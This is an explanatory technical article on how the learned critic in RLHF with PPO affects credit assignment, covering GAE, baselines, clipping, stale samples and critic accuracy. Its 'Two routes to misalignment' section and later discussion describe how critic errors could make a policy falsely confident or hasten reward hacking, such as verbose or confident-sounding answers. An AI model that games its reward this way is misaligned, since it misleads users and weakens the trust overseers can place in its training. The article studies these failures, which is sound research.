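# How the learned critic shapes what a language model learns in preference fine-tuning

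## What does the critic do in preference fine-tuning?

After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, developers use preference fine-tuning to adjust the model toward responses that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a network called the reward model learns to score responses roughly as those people would, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher.

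Many RLHF systems train another network, called the critic, alongside the language model. Partway through a response, the critic estimates how well the finished response will score. Its estimates help determine which tokens training makes more or less likely, so an error in the critic can change the model's behaviour even when the reward stays the same.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF; Lambert, 2026) lists preference fine-tuning as one of three kinds of training that follow pretraining. Instruction tuning comes before it and teaches the model to answer in a question-and-answer format. The newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. It uses many of the same methods as RLHF, and much of the evidence on critics comes from it.

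### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. In the first step, the contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced the supervised starting model.

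For the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then took the supervised model, removed its final layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a finished response. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

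where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The data are noisy: contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the third step, the language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the scores. People don't write or rank any answers in this step. From here on, we call the language model the policy, as is standard in reinforcement learning. The policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far.

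The reward model is only dependable on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that chases its scores will soon produce other kinds of text. So the reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model; and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for it: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to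 those the reward model was trained on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that without such a penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense that scores well.

### One score, many tokens

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, the reward model scored entire summaries and gave no reward at intermediate steps. The summaries were supposed to stay under 48 tokens. A chatbot's answer also gets a single score, though it can run to many hundreds of tokens.

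Suppose a policy explains clearly what a drug does but then states the wrong dose, and the reward model gives the answer a low score. The score doesn't show that the dose was the problem. The simplest learning rule, REINFORCE, applies the response's score to every token in it, so it treats the clear explanation the same as the error. With enough samples, the policy can still learn to favor clear explanations, since they also appear in answers that score well. But the process is noisy, and samples cost money. The problem of deciding which tokens deserve credit or blame for a final reward is called credit assignment.

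The formula that reinforcement learning follows is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$J$ is the average reward that training tries to raise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled responses. $T$ is the length of the response in tokens. $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all response tokens before $a_t$. $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. $A_t$ is a number that sets how far to move, and training makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. REINFORCE in its simplest form uses the reward of the whole response as $A_t$.

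A better number needs a notion of how things stood before the token and after it. The value function supplies this. $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ is the reward that the policy $\pi$ would collect on average if it continued from the prefix $s_t$. The advantage of a token is how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at the same point. Adding a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix, so for language models the advantage takes a simple form:

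$$A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=r_t+V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at step $t$. Apart from the token's share of the KL penalty, that is zero until the last token, when the reward model's score comes in. Leaving the penalty aside, then, a token's advantage is the change in the expected score when the policy writes it. In the drug example the value would hold steady through the explanation and fall at the wrong dose, and the fall lands on the tokens that caused it.

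The value of a prefix depends on the policy as well as on the text. If the policy usually corrects a wrong dose in the next sentence, the error lowers the value only slightly. As training changes the policy, the value of the same prefix changes too.

### How the critic's estimates enter the update

Nobody can compute the value function exactly, because it averages over every possible continuation. The critic is a network $V_\phi$, with its own weights $\phi$, that approximates it. In the setup of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), as in many others, it has the same architecture as the reward model and starts from the reward model's weights, but it can output a number at any token of the response. Training reduces its squared error:

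$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t\big)^2\Big]$$

The target $\hat V_t$ can be the reward observed over the rest of the response, or it can be $r_t+V_\phi(s_{t+1})$, the immediate reward plus the critic's prediction one token later. Using the critic's own prediction in its target is called bootstrapping. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. The observed reward is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample, while the bootstrapped target varies less but is biased.

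Estimating the advantage involves the same choice. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), starts from the one-step error

$$\delta_t=r_t-V_\phi(s_t)+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})$$

and adds up the errors from the current token to the end of the response, giving later ones less weight:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF normally sets it to 1, so it has no effect. The setting that matters is $\lambda$, which ranges from 0 to 1. At $\lambda=0$, only the first term remains, and the advantage is the difference between two neighbouring predictions of the critic, plus any reward at that step. At $\lambda=1$, the predictions in between cancel, and the advantage is the reward collected from that token onward minus the critic's prediction before the token. The critic then serves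 only as a baseline, which is subtracted from the reward to reduce noise without changing the average update.

A four-token response shows the difference. In this example, the response earns a final reward of 1, and we ignore the KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first token, 0.3 after the second and 0.8 after the third. The response ends with the fourth token, so there is nothing left to predict after it.

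| Token | Critic's value before it | Critic's value after it | Reward at this step | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 | 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | none | 1 | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 |

With $\lambda=1$, training reinforces all four tokens, because the response did better than the critic predicted at every point. With $\lambda=0$, it discourages the second token, because the critic's prediction halved after it, even though the response and its reward are the same in both columns. The second token's advantage changes sign at $\lambda=0.5$. If the critic was right that the second token lowered the expected reward and the third raised it again, $\lambda=0$ gives the better training signal. If the critic's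 prediction of 0.3 was wrong, training with $\lambda=0$ makes a good token less likely.

Most RLHF systems with a critic pass these advantages to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves on one batch of responses. Generating responses is expensive, so PPO typically takes between one and four gradient steps on each batch, as Lambert notes, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the gap with the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the old policy sampled it. It then maximizes

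$$J_{\mathrm{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

averaged over the tokens in the batch. The clip function holds the ratio inside a band of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of 1. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$, and suppose the second token in the example had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. With the advantage of +0.4, the token pushes its own probability up until it passes 0.12, and from then on it adds nothing to the update. With the advantage of −0.3, it pushes the probability down until it falls below 0.08. Clipping limits the damage that a bad estimate can do in one batch. It does nothing about an advantage with the wrong sign, and the next batch may well bring another.

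### What is left of the critic after training

RLHF with PPO keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the critic. After training, most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy, and they usually don't save or release the critic (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023, *Don't throw away your value model!*).

Ordinarily, the critic can affect the finished model only through the policy updates it shaped during training. These effects can build up because the policy generates its own training data. If training discourages a token early on, that token appears less often in later batches, which leaves fewer chances to find out that it was harmless. When the critic and the policy share weights, training the critic also changes the policy directly. Stiennon and colleagues gave the two networks separate weights to stop the critic's updates from partially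 destroying the policy early in training.

A few researchers do keep the critic. Liu, Cohen and colleagues used it while the policy was generating text, to search a few tokens ahead for promising continuations. On a chatbot task built on human comparisons, where the reward was a learned preference model, human judges preferred the results 5 percentage points more often. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) froze a critic from a PPO run on mathematics problems, where the reward came from a checker, and continued training with the critic's calibrated output as the only reward. The policy at first outperformed ordinary PPO with the checker, then lost the gain. In systems like these, which are still unusual, the critic's errors directly affect the output or become errors in the reward.

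### Two routes to misalignment

There are two ways in which a critic could leave a model with behaviour that people did not want.

The policy can learn something that neither the reward nor the people who compared responses favoured. Suppose the critic's predictions drop whenever a response admits uncertainty, although the reward model scores such responses as highly as confident ones. With a low $\lambda$, training would discourage the words that express doubt, and the finished model would sound surer than it should.

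(b) The policy exploits the reward's own flaws faster, or exploits different ones. Suppose the reward model overrates long answers. A critic that predicts this accurately will credit exactly the tokens that lead to more text, and the policy may become long-winded in fewer updates than with a cruder signal. If the reward model also overrates a confident tone, but the critic predicts the effect of length well and the effect of tone poorly, the policy is likely to exploit length first, even though the critic created neither flaw.

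Rescoring finished responses with the reward model can help distinguish (a) from (b). Under (b), the unwanted habit raises the score even though human judges dislike it. Under (a), the habit does not raise the score, so the reward model cannot explain why the policy acquired it. A more accurate critic should help with (a) but could make (b) worse, because a policy that learns more efficiently from a flawed reward also learns the flaws more efficiently.

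*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues more optimistically that value estimates are resistant to reward hacking (exploiting the reward's flaws) because they act as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged on average. This argument has some force against (a), at least where the critic is only a baseline, as at $\lambda=1$. It is weaker against (b), because an unchanged objective still has its flaws, and the policy can still exploit them eventually.

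### How much attention has the critic had?

Surveys of what goes wrong in RLHF discuss the critic very little. Casper and colleagues devote separate sections to problems with human feedback, the reward model and the policy. The reward model section covers misspecified values, poor generalization, reward hacking and the difficulty of evaluation. The survey mentions value functions only once, listing "the biased nature of value functions" among several reasons why reinforcement learning is unstable. Route (a) would fit in the policy section, which covers bad outcomes that occur even when the reward accurately reflects human judgement, but the survey does not connect the critic to any of the specific failures listed there.

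In a later survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) likewise mention the value function as a way to reduce variance and as a source of extra computation. None of the four statistical challenges they list concerns the critic. Those challenges are disagreement among annotators, the choice of which comparisons to collect, uncertainty in the reward model, and reward hacking.

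Some of the imbalance is reasonable, because the reward model defines what counts as success and even a perfect critic wouldn't repair a bad definition. The field has also been shifting, as *Le Critique* (2026) describes, toward critic-free methods such as GRPO, which compare several sampled responses to the same prompt, avoid maintaining another large network, and often do better than methods with a critic when the critic fits poorly. Removing the critic also removes its faults, which may be why few people have treated them as a safety question.

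Researchers have studied how to initialize the critic, what targets to train it on and how to make it more accurate, although *Bringing Value Models Back* calls value modelling "underexplored" beyond standard PPO. These surveys barely cover how an inaccurate critic leads to a misaligned model, a step that remains close to unexamined.

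## When does a critic's error change what the model learns?

Depending on λ, the same large critic error can either leave the average policy update correct or make training favour tokens that earn no extra reward. A short proof explains most of this difference.

### Why a baseline is harmless on average

Take a prefix $s_t$, and let $b(s_t)$ be any number that depends on the prefix alone. If training subtracts $b(s_t)$ from the reward, the expected policy gradient at that prefix falls by

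$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\big]=b(s_t)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}=b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)=b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the policy's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) proved a general version in which the subtracted quantity may depend on anything that happened before the action. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) wrote out the proof for tokens and prefixes.

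With λ = 1, and ignoring the KL penalty, the advantage of a token is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, the final reward minus the critic's prediction before the token. Because that prediction depends only on the prefix, its errors add noise to the gradient estimate but don't bias it, however large they are.

Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and after either one the response earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A correct critic predicts 0.5 before the choice, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. A critic that predicts 0.8 gives +0.2 and −0.8, an average of −0.3, so on average training lowers the probability of whichever token was sampled. But lowering one token's probability raises the other's, so the effects cancel over many samples. The error still makes the updates noisier, raising the mean squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.34, so training needs 36%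 more samples to estimate the update equally well.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The advantage doesn't use the critic's predictions for later prefixes. This holds at λ = 1.
- The prediction contains no information about the token that training is judging, beyond what the prefix already reveals. *Le Critique* states this as independence from the current token given the prefix. A fixed reference answer is allowed, but the response's own later tokens and reward are not.
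- The current policy wrote the response, or the update corrects fully for the difference.
- No other factor in the update varies with the token or its reward.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average update, and a real training run makes a limited number of noisy updates. RLHF with PPO usually breaks several of the conditions at once, including the one on λ.

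### What changes when λ is below 1

The two tokens still have equal true success rates of 0.5. The critic is now correct everywhere except after the first token, where it predicts 0.8 until the reward arrives $k$ tokens later.

GAE adds up the critic's one-step errors. When the first token appears, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which contributes +0.3. While the prediction stays at 0.8, the errors are zero. At the end the reward replaces the prediction, and the error is $R-0.8$, or −0.3 on average. GAE multiplies that last error by $\lambda^k$, so the expected advantage of the first token is

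$$0.3-0.3\lambda^k=0.3\,(1-\lambda^k)$$

The first token's true advantage is zero, and so is the second token's expected advantage. Training therefore gains no reward by moving probability toward the first token.

| Tokens until the reward arrives (k) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.298 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

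At λ = 0.95 and $k=100$, the reward barely affects the first token's advantage, which is 0.301 if the response succeeds and 0.295 if it fails. The estimate hardly varies from sample to sample, but it is wrong every time, so collecting more samples doesn't help. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than variance because, even with unlimited data, bias can lead training to a poor solution that is not even a local optimum.

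The error can also make the expected advantage negative. If the critic that marks down admissions of uncertainty lowered its estimate by 0.3 for 100 tokens, the words that express doubt would have an expected advantage of about −0.298.

A general formula shows which errors matter. Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error, $V_\phi(s)=V^\pi(s)+e(s)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_t\mid s_t,a_t\big]=A^\pi(s_t,a_t)-e(s_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l})\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

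The term $e(s_t)$ depends only on the prefix, so it cancels by the baseline proof. The errors in the sum belong to later prefixes, which contain the token $a_t$, so they cancel only if they are the same on average whichever token the policy picks. For example, if the critic overrated everything after both tokens by 0.3, the choice between them would not be affected. But if it were accurate nearly everywhere and overrated whatever follows one stock phrase, the policy would learn to use that phrase. The critic's average error therefore doesn't reliably show how much it harms learning.

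The weights in the sum add up to $1-\lambda^{T-t}$, which leaves $\lambda^{T-t}$ for the final reward. In long responses, the advantages of early tokens therefore depend mainly on the critic, and its systematic errors can outweigh the reward (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026, *Best Practice Critic Optimization*). In one of the paper's setups, where a checker provided the reward on mathematics problems, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 made training unstable.

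Schulman and colleagues also describe GAE as a form of reward shaping, which adds a bonus at each step equal to the rise in some score, in this case the critic's prediction. With λ = 1, later deductions fully cancel any bonus a response gets for raising the prediction. With λ below 1, the token that raised the prediction still gets the whole bonus, but deductions count less the later they come, so the critic acts partly as a second reward.

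Setting λ below 1 lets in some of the critic's error but reduces noise. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, with a programmed reward, and found that λ below 1 did little harm when the critic was reasonably accurate. According to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the usual RLHF default of 0.95 comes from simulated robotics and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and their totals are noisy. In preference fine-tuning, one score arrives at the end, possibly a thousand tokens after the choice that mattered. At that distance, with a λ of 0.95, the first token of the example still gets the critic's full error.

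### Can any critic be used without adding bias?

Yuan and colleagues proposed training the critic with λ = 1 while computing the policy's advantages with a lower λ, such as 0.95. They supported this with a derivation, which begins by rewriting the advantage as

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}G_t^{(l)}+\lambda^{T-t}R-V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $G_t^{(l)}$ is the reward collected over the next $l$ tokens plus the critic's prediction after them, $V_\phi(s_{t+l})$. The derivation then drops the last term, $V_\phi(s_t)$, which the baseline proof allows. From this the paper concludes that any value function at all can be used here without making the policy gradient more biased.

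The conclusion doesn't follow, because every $G_t^{(l)}$ still contains a prediction that the critic makes after the token and that the token affects. In the two-token example, the remaining expression has an expected value of $0.5+0.3(1-\lambda^k)$ for the first token and 0.5 for the second. The difference, $0.3(1-\lambda^k)$, is exactly the bias in the table. The claim is correct at λ = 1, where the factor $1-\lambda$ is zero and removes the sum, but false at λ = 0.95, the value the paper suggests for the policy.

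Using different settings of λ for the critic's training and for the policy's advantages does not itself create bias. The bias depends on how wrong the critic is, so if training the critic with λ = 1 makes it more accurate, the policy benefits even when its advantages use λ = 0.95. This is a decent argument for the recipe, which did well on competition mathematics with a rule-based checker as the reward. The same paper attributes PPO's early collapse to a badly initialized critic that inflated the advantages of early tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any critic will work.

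### Does an unchanged objective prevent reward hacking?

*Bringing Value Models Back* argues that value estimates avoid a kind of reward hacking that process reward models allow, because value estimates do not change the expected objective. Process reward models are networks that score each step of a solution and add those scores to the reward, so a policy can raise its reward by writing steps that score well even if they are poor.

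The premise is roughly true of the paper's runs, which used λ = 1. Those runs also normalized advantages by batch and clipped the update at 0.2, and both steps weaken the guarantee. The premise fails at λ = 0.95. The first token in the example gains because it raises the critic's prediction. The paper finds the same weakness in process reward models.

Even where the premise holds, it supports less than the paper claims. With λ = 1, the policy gains nothing, on average, from text that the critic overrates, so the critic is not an additional target for exploitation, as a process reward model would be. But the objective is unchanged, so any flaws in the reward itself remain. The experiments can't settle the matter because they used a correctness check on mathematics problems and measured accuracy rather than exploitation of a learned reward.

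### Clipping and rescaling

*Le Critique* writes the policy update with an extra weight $w_t$ on each token, which stands for the effects of clipping, standardization, importance ratios or masking. The baseline's contribution then becomes

$$b(s_t)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,w_t(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)$$

which in general is zero only if the weight is the same for every token.

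PPO's clipping gives some tokens zero weight, depending partly on the sign of the advantage. Suppose two tokens had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 when the policy generated the responses, and earlier updates on the same batch have moved both to 0.5. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.25 and 0.83, and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. Both tokens always lead to a reward of 0.5, so the correct advantage for both is zero.

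If the critic predicts 0.3, both advantages are +0.2. The two pushes would cancel without clipping, but the first token has already passed the upper limit, so clipping removes its push. The second token's push then moves the policy back toward its old probabilities. If the critic instead predicts 0.7, both advantages are −0.2. Neither token has passed the lower limit, which is the one that applies to negative advantages, so the pushes cancel. An overestimate and an underestimate of the same size therefore have different effects. The error probably does little harm while few tokens reach the limits, and it does none on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1.

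Many PPO implementations also subtract the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Qi and colleagues object to both operations. Subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage negative. For example, if the batch averages +0.2, an advantage of +0.1 becomes -0.1, and PPO discourages the token. In a large batch the mean is nearly constant, so by the baseline proof the effects of these sign changes mostly cancel, although the changes still affect which tokens PPO clips.

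Dividing advantages by their standard deviation seems the more serious problem. As the policy approaches the best it can do, true advantages shrink, and the updates should shrink with them. But if the standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, the division multiplies every advantage by 50, and a critic error of 0.01 becomes 0.5 in the update. Batches with little spread also get too much weight, so the average over batches no longer matches the true gradient. In Qi and colleagues' runs on mathematics problems with a checker, normalized advantages grew in magnitude during training, while raw ones stayed small.

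### Stale samples

The baseline proof assumes that the current policy generated the responses. Many systems generate responses on separate machines while training continues, so the responses come from a slightly older policy $\mu$. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes this mismatch between generation and training as inevitable in practical systems. If the update doesn't correct for it, the baseline contributes $b(s_t)\sum_a\mu(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)$. The sum doesn't vanish because the probabilities $\mu(a\mid s_t)$ no longer match the $\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)$ inside the logarithm.

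*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect for a constant baseline $c$ applied to whole responses. A positive $c$ pushes the policy away from the distribution that produced the samples, and a negative $c$ pulls the policy toward it. The effect disappears when the policy matches that distribution. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, with answer correctness as the reward, the choice of baseline was essential to good performance on stale data.

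The same algebra applies to the critic's estimate at each prefix. Uncorrected training pushes the policy away from what the older policy wrote next if the estimate is too high, and back toward it if the estimate is too low. The critic's error therefore changes which text the model learns to write, even at λ = 1.

Training can make an exact correction by multiplying each response's update by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. But this ratio can become extreme for long responses. Over 1,000 tokens, it is about 21,000 if each token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if each has become 1% less likely. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes this exponential growth and shrinkage, and describes clipping or normalizing the ratios as the usual remedy. This makes training steadier but introduces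 some bias, so the correction is no longer exact.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, asked when training on stale data would at least leave the best policy unchanged if it started from that policy. They proved that, for the class of updates they studied, this can happen in only two ways. Either the update uses the full-response ratios, or it includes both a KL penalty and a baseline equal to the best achievable value for the prompt, with the penalty counted in that value.

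The KL penalty helps because, at the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response to a prompt that the reference model could have produced. If the baseline equals that amount, every advantage is zero, so it no longer matters which model generated the samples. If the baseline is off by 0.1, every advantage is off by 0.1, and on stale samples these errors don't cancel. Cao and colleagues show that a deliberate constant shift can be useful because it makes training more cautious about responses that are scarce in the data. An accidental shift would also change how cautious training is. Their theorem uses a baseline that depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't directly cover a critic that makes a new prediction at every token.

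### Can an unbiased baseline still change the outcome?

If λ is 1, the samples are fresh, and training neither clips nor rescales, the average update is correct for any critic. But each sampled update changes the policy that produces the next sample, so a chance result early in training can make similar results more likely later.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues studied this in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) using bandit problems, where the policy makes a single choice and each option has a reward set by the researchers. They used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled option. In one problem, the rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose these options with probabilities of roughly 0.6%, 12% and 88%, strongly favouring the worst one.

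One experiment tested two baselines, 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one that minimizes the variance of the update. Both give the same average update and the same variance, so standard optimization theory gives no reason to expect different results. In all 15 runs with the higher baseline, the policy reached the best option, though sometimes slowly. In the 15 runs with the lower one, policies quickly settled on a single option, and some settled on the one with a reward of 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also got stuck on that option, but none did when the baseline was the true value function, even though its variance was higher.

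The baseline affects what the policy learns because it can change the sign of the update. With a low baseline, the reward minus the baseline is positive for almost any option, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happens to sample. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, sampling an option tends to make it less likely, so the policy keeps trying the alternatives.

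In a simpler problem with rewards of 1 and 0, they set the baseline to −1 and ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes. The policy ended on the zero-reward option in 5%, 14% and 22% of the trials, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also proved that, in one problem, the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of leading to a worse option, while a baseline with higher variance reaches the best option with certainty. The higher-variance baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so the best option becomes more likely after every update, whichever option the policy samples.

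The same pattern appeared in a longer task, a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms with programmed rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 for reaching different goals. Lower baselines made the policy deterministic sooner, and with the lowest baseline it could not reach any goal in time. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more reward but stayed somewhat random and never fully settled on the best route.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why the value function works well as a baseline in this setting. Without a baseline, the natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling on a worse option forever. With the true value as the baseline, it reaches the best policy with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance can't explain the difference.

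The baseline affects how fast the policy commits to one option. Suppose the policy keeps sampling the same mediocre option. Without a baseline, each sample gives that option a push of similar size, and the combined probability of all the others shrinks exponentially, fast enough that the policy may never sample another one. With the true value as the baseline, the push shrinks toward zero, because the value approaches that option's own reward as the policy comes to choose it almost always. The probability of sampling something else then falls no faster than $1/t$ after $t$ updates. Because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, the policy is certain to sample another option eventually.

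A policy can take a long time to move away from a suboptimal option. In one simulation with 20 options and noisy rewards set by the researchers, the policy began with an 88% probability on an option worth 0.95, while the best option was worth 0.97. It took about 8 million updates to move away from the initially favored option.

Mei and colleagues assumed the true value function and left open the question of estimated baselines, which are what a trained critic provides. Their argument suggests that if the critic stays 0.1 too low, the push toward the favoured option never falls below 0.1, and the exponential commitment returns in this setting. An overestimate would tend to keep the policy undecided for longer. Applied to language models, the argument predicts that a critic that consistently underestimates would make a policy settle early on whichever phrasings it sampled first, even with λ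 = 1 and a sound reward.

That prediction calls for caution because none of these experiments involved a language model, and PPO does not use the natural policy gradient. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better option in their two-option problem, although in practice it could stay near the worse one for a long time. They also proved that early luck cannot leave the policy stuck on a worse option, whatever the baseline, if training samples every option often enough and corrects for the altered sampling. Large batches and a KL penalty probably soften the effect in preference fine-tuning, but these papers don't show how much of it remains with a real critic.

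## How accurate are trained critics within a response?

To assign credit well, a critic must distinguish steps that raise the expected reward from steps that lower it. Several groups have tested standard critics on this and found that they did little better than guessing. In every language-model experiment in this section, the reward came from checking the final answer or running the code, not from a learned preference model.

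### Checking a critic with sampled continuations

Because a language model can continue from any prefix, researchers can estimate a prefix's value by giving the policy the prompt and partial response, having it finish the response $K$ times, and averaging the rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this Monte Carlo estimate is the share of continuations that succeed. Scores from a reward model could be averaged the same way. Researchers then compare the estimate with the critic's prediction for the same prefix.

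The estimate is right on average but noisy. If the true success rate is $p$, an estimate from $K$ continuations has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At $p=0.5$ that is 0.03 with 256 continuations and 0.11 with 20, so even a perfect critic would look slightly wrong. The estimate also holds only for the policy that wrote the continuations, so researchers have to sample again at every stage of training they want to check.

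### What explained variance can hide

A common summary of a critic's quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in a target that the predictions account for:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum_g (v_g-\hat v_g)^2}{\sum_g (v_g-\bar v)^2}$$

Here $v_g$ is the target for prefix $g$, $\hat v_g$ is the critic's prediction, and $\bar v$ is the mean of the targets. The targets can be the rewards the critic trains on or Monte Carlo values, which give a more direct test. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts $\bar v$ scores 0.

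Most of the variation may lie between problems, because some are easy and others hard. A critic can then score well without any idea of which steps helped. Take one easy and one hard problem, with three prefixes each:

| Prefix | True value | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, step 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Easy problem, step 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy problem, step 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
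| Hard problem, step 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hard problem, step 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hard problem, step 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Critic A has an explained variance of 0.96 even though its prediction never changes within a response. Critic B predicts every change in the wrong direction and still has an explained variance of 0.84.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, separate the two kinds of error. For response $i$ with $m_i$ prefixes, true values $q_{i,t}$ and predictions $v_{i,t}$, the mean squared error over $N$ responses is

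$$\frac1N\sum_i(\bar v_i-\bar q_i)^2+\frac1N\sum_i\frac1{m_i}\sum_t\big[(v_{i,t}-\bar v_i)-(q_{i,t}-\bar q_i)\big]^2$$

where a bar marks the mean over one response. The first term is zero for both critics in the table, and all of their error is in the second.

### VinePPO's tests

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran the check on DeepSeekMath 7B, a model specialized in mathematics. They trained it with PPO on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They split each response into reasoning steps and sampled 256 continuations at each step. There was no reward model to initialize the critic from, so the critic's errors can't come from that initialization.

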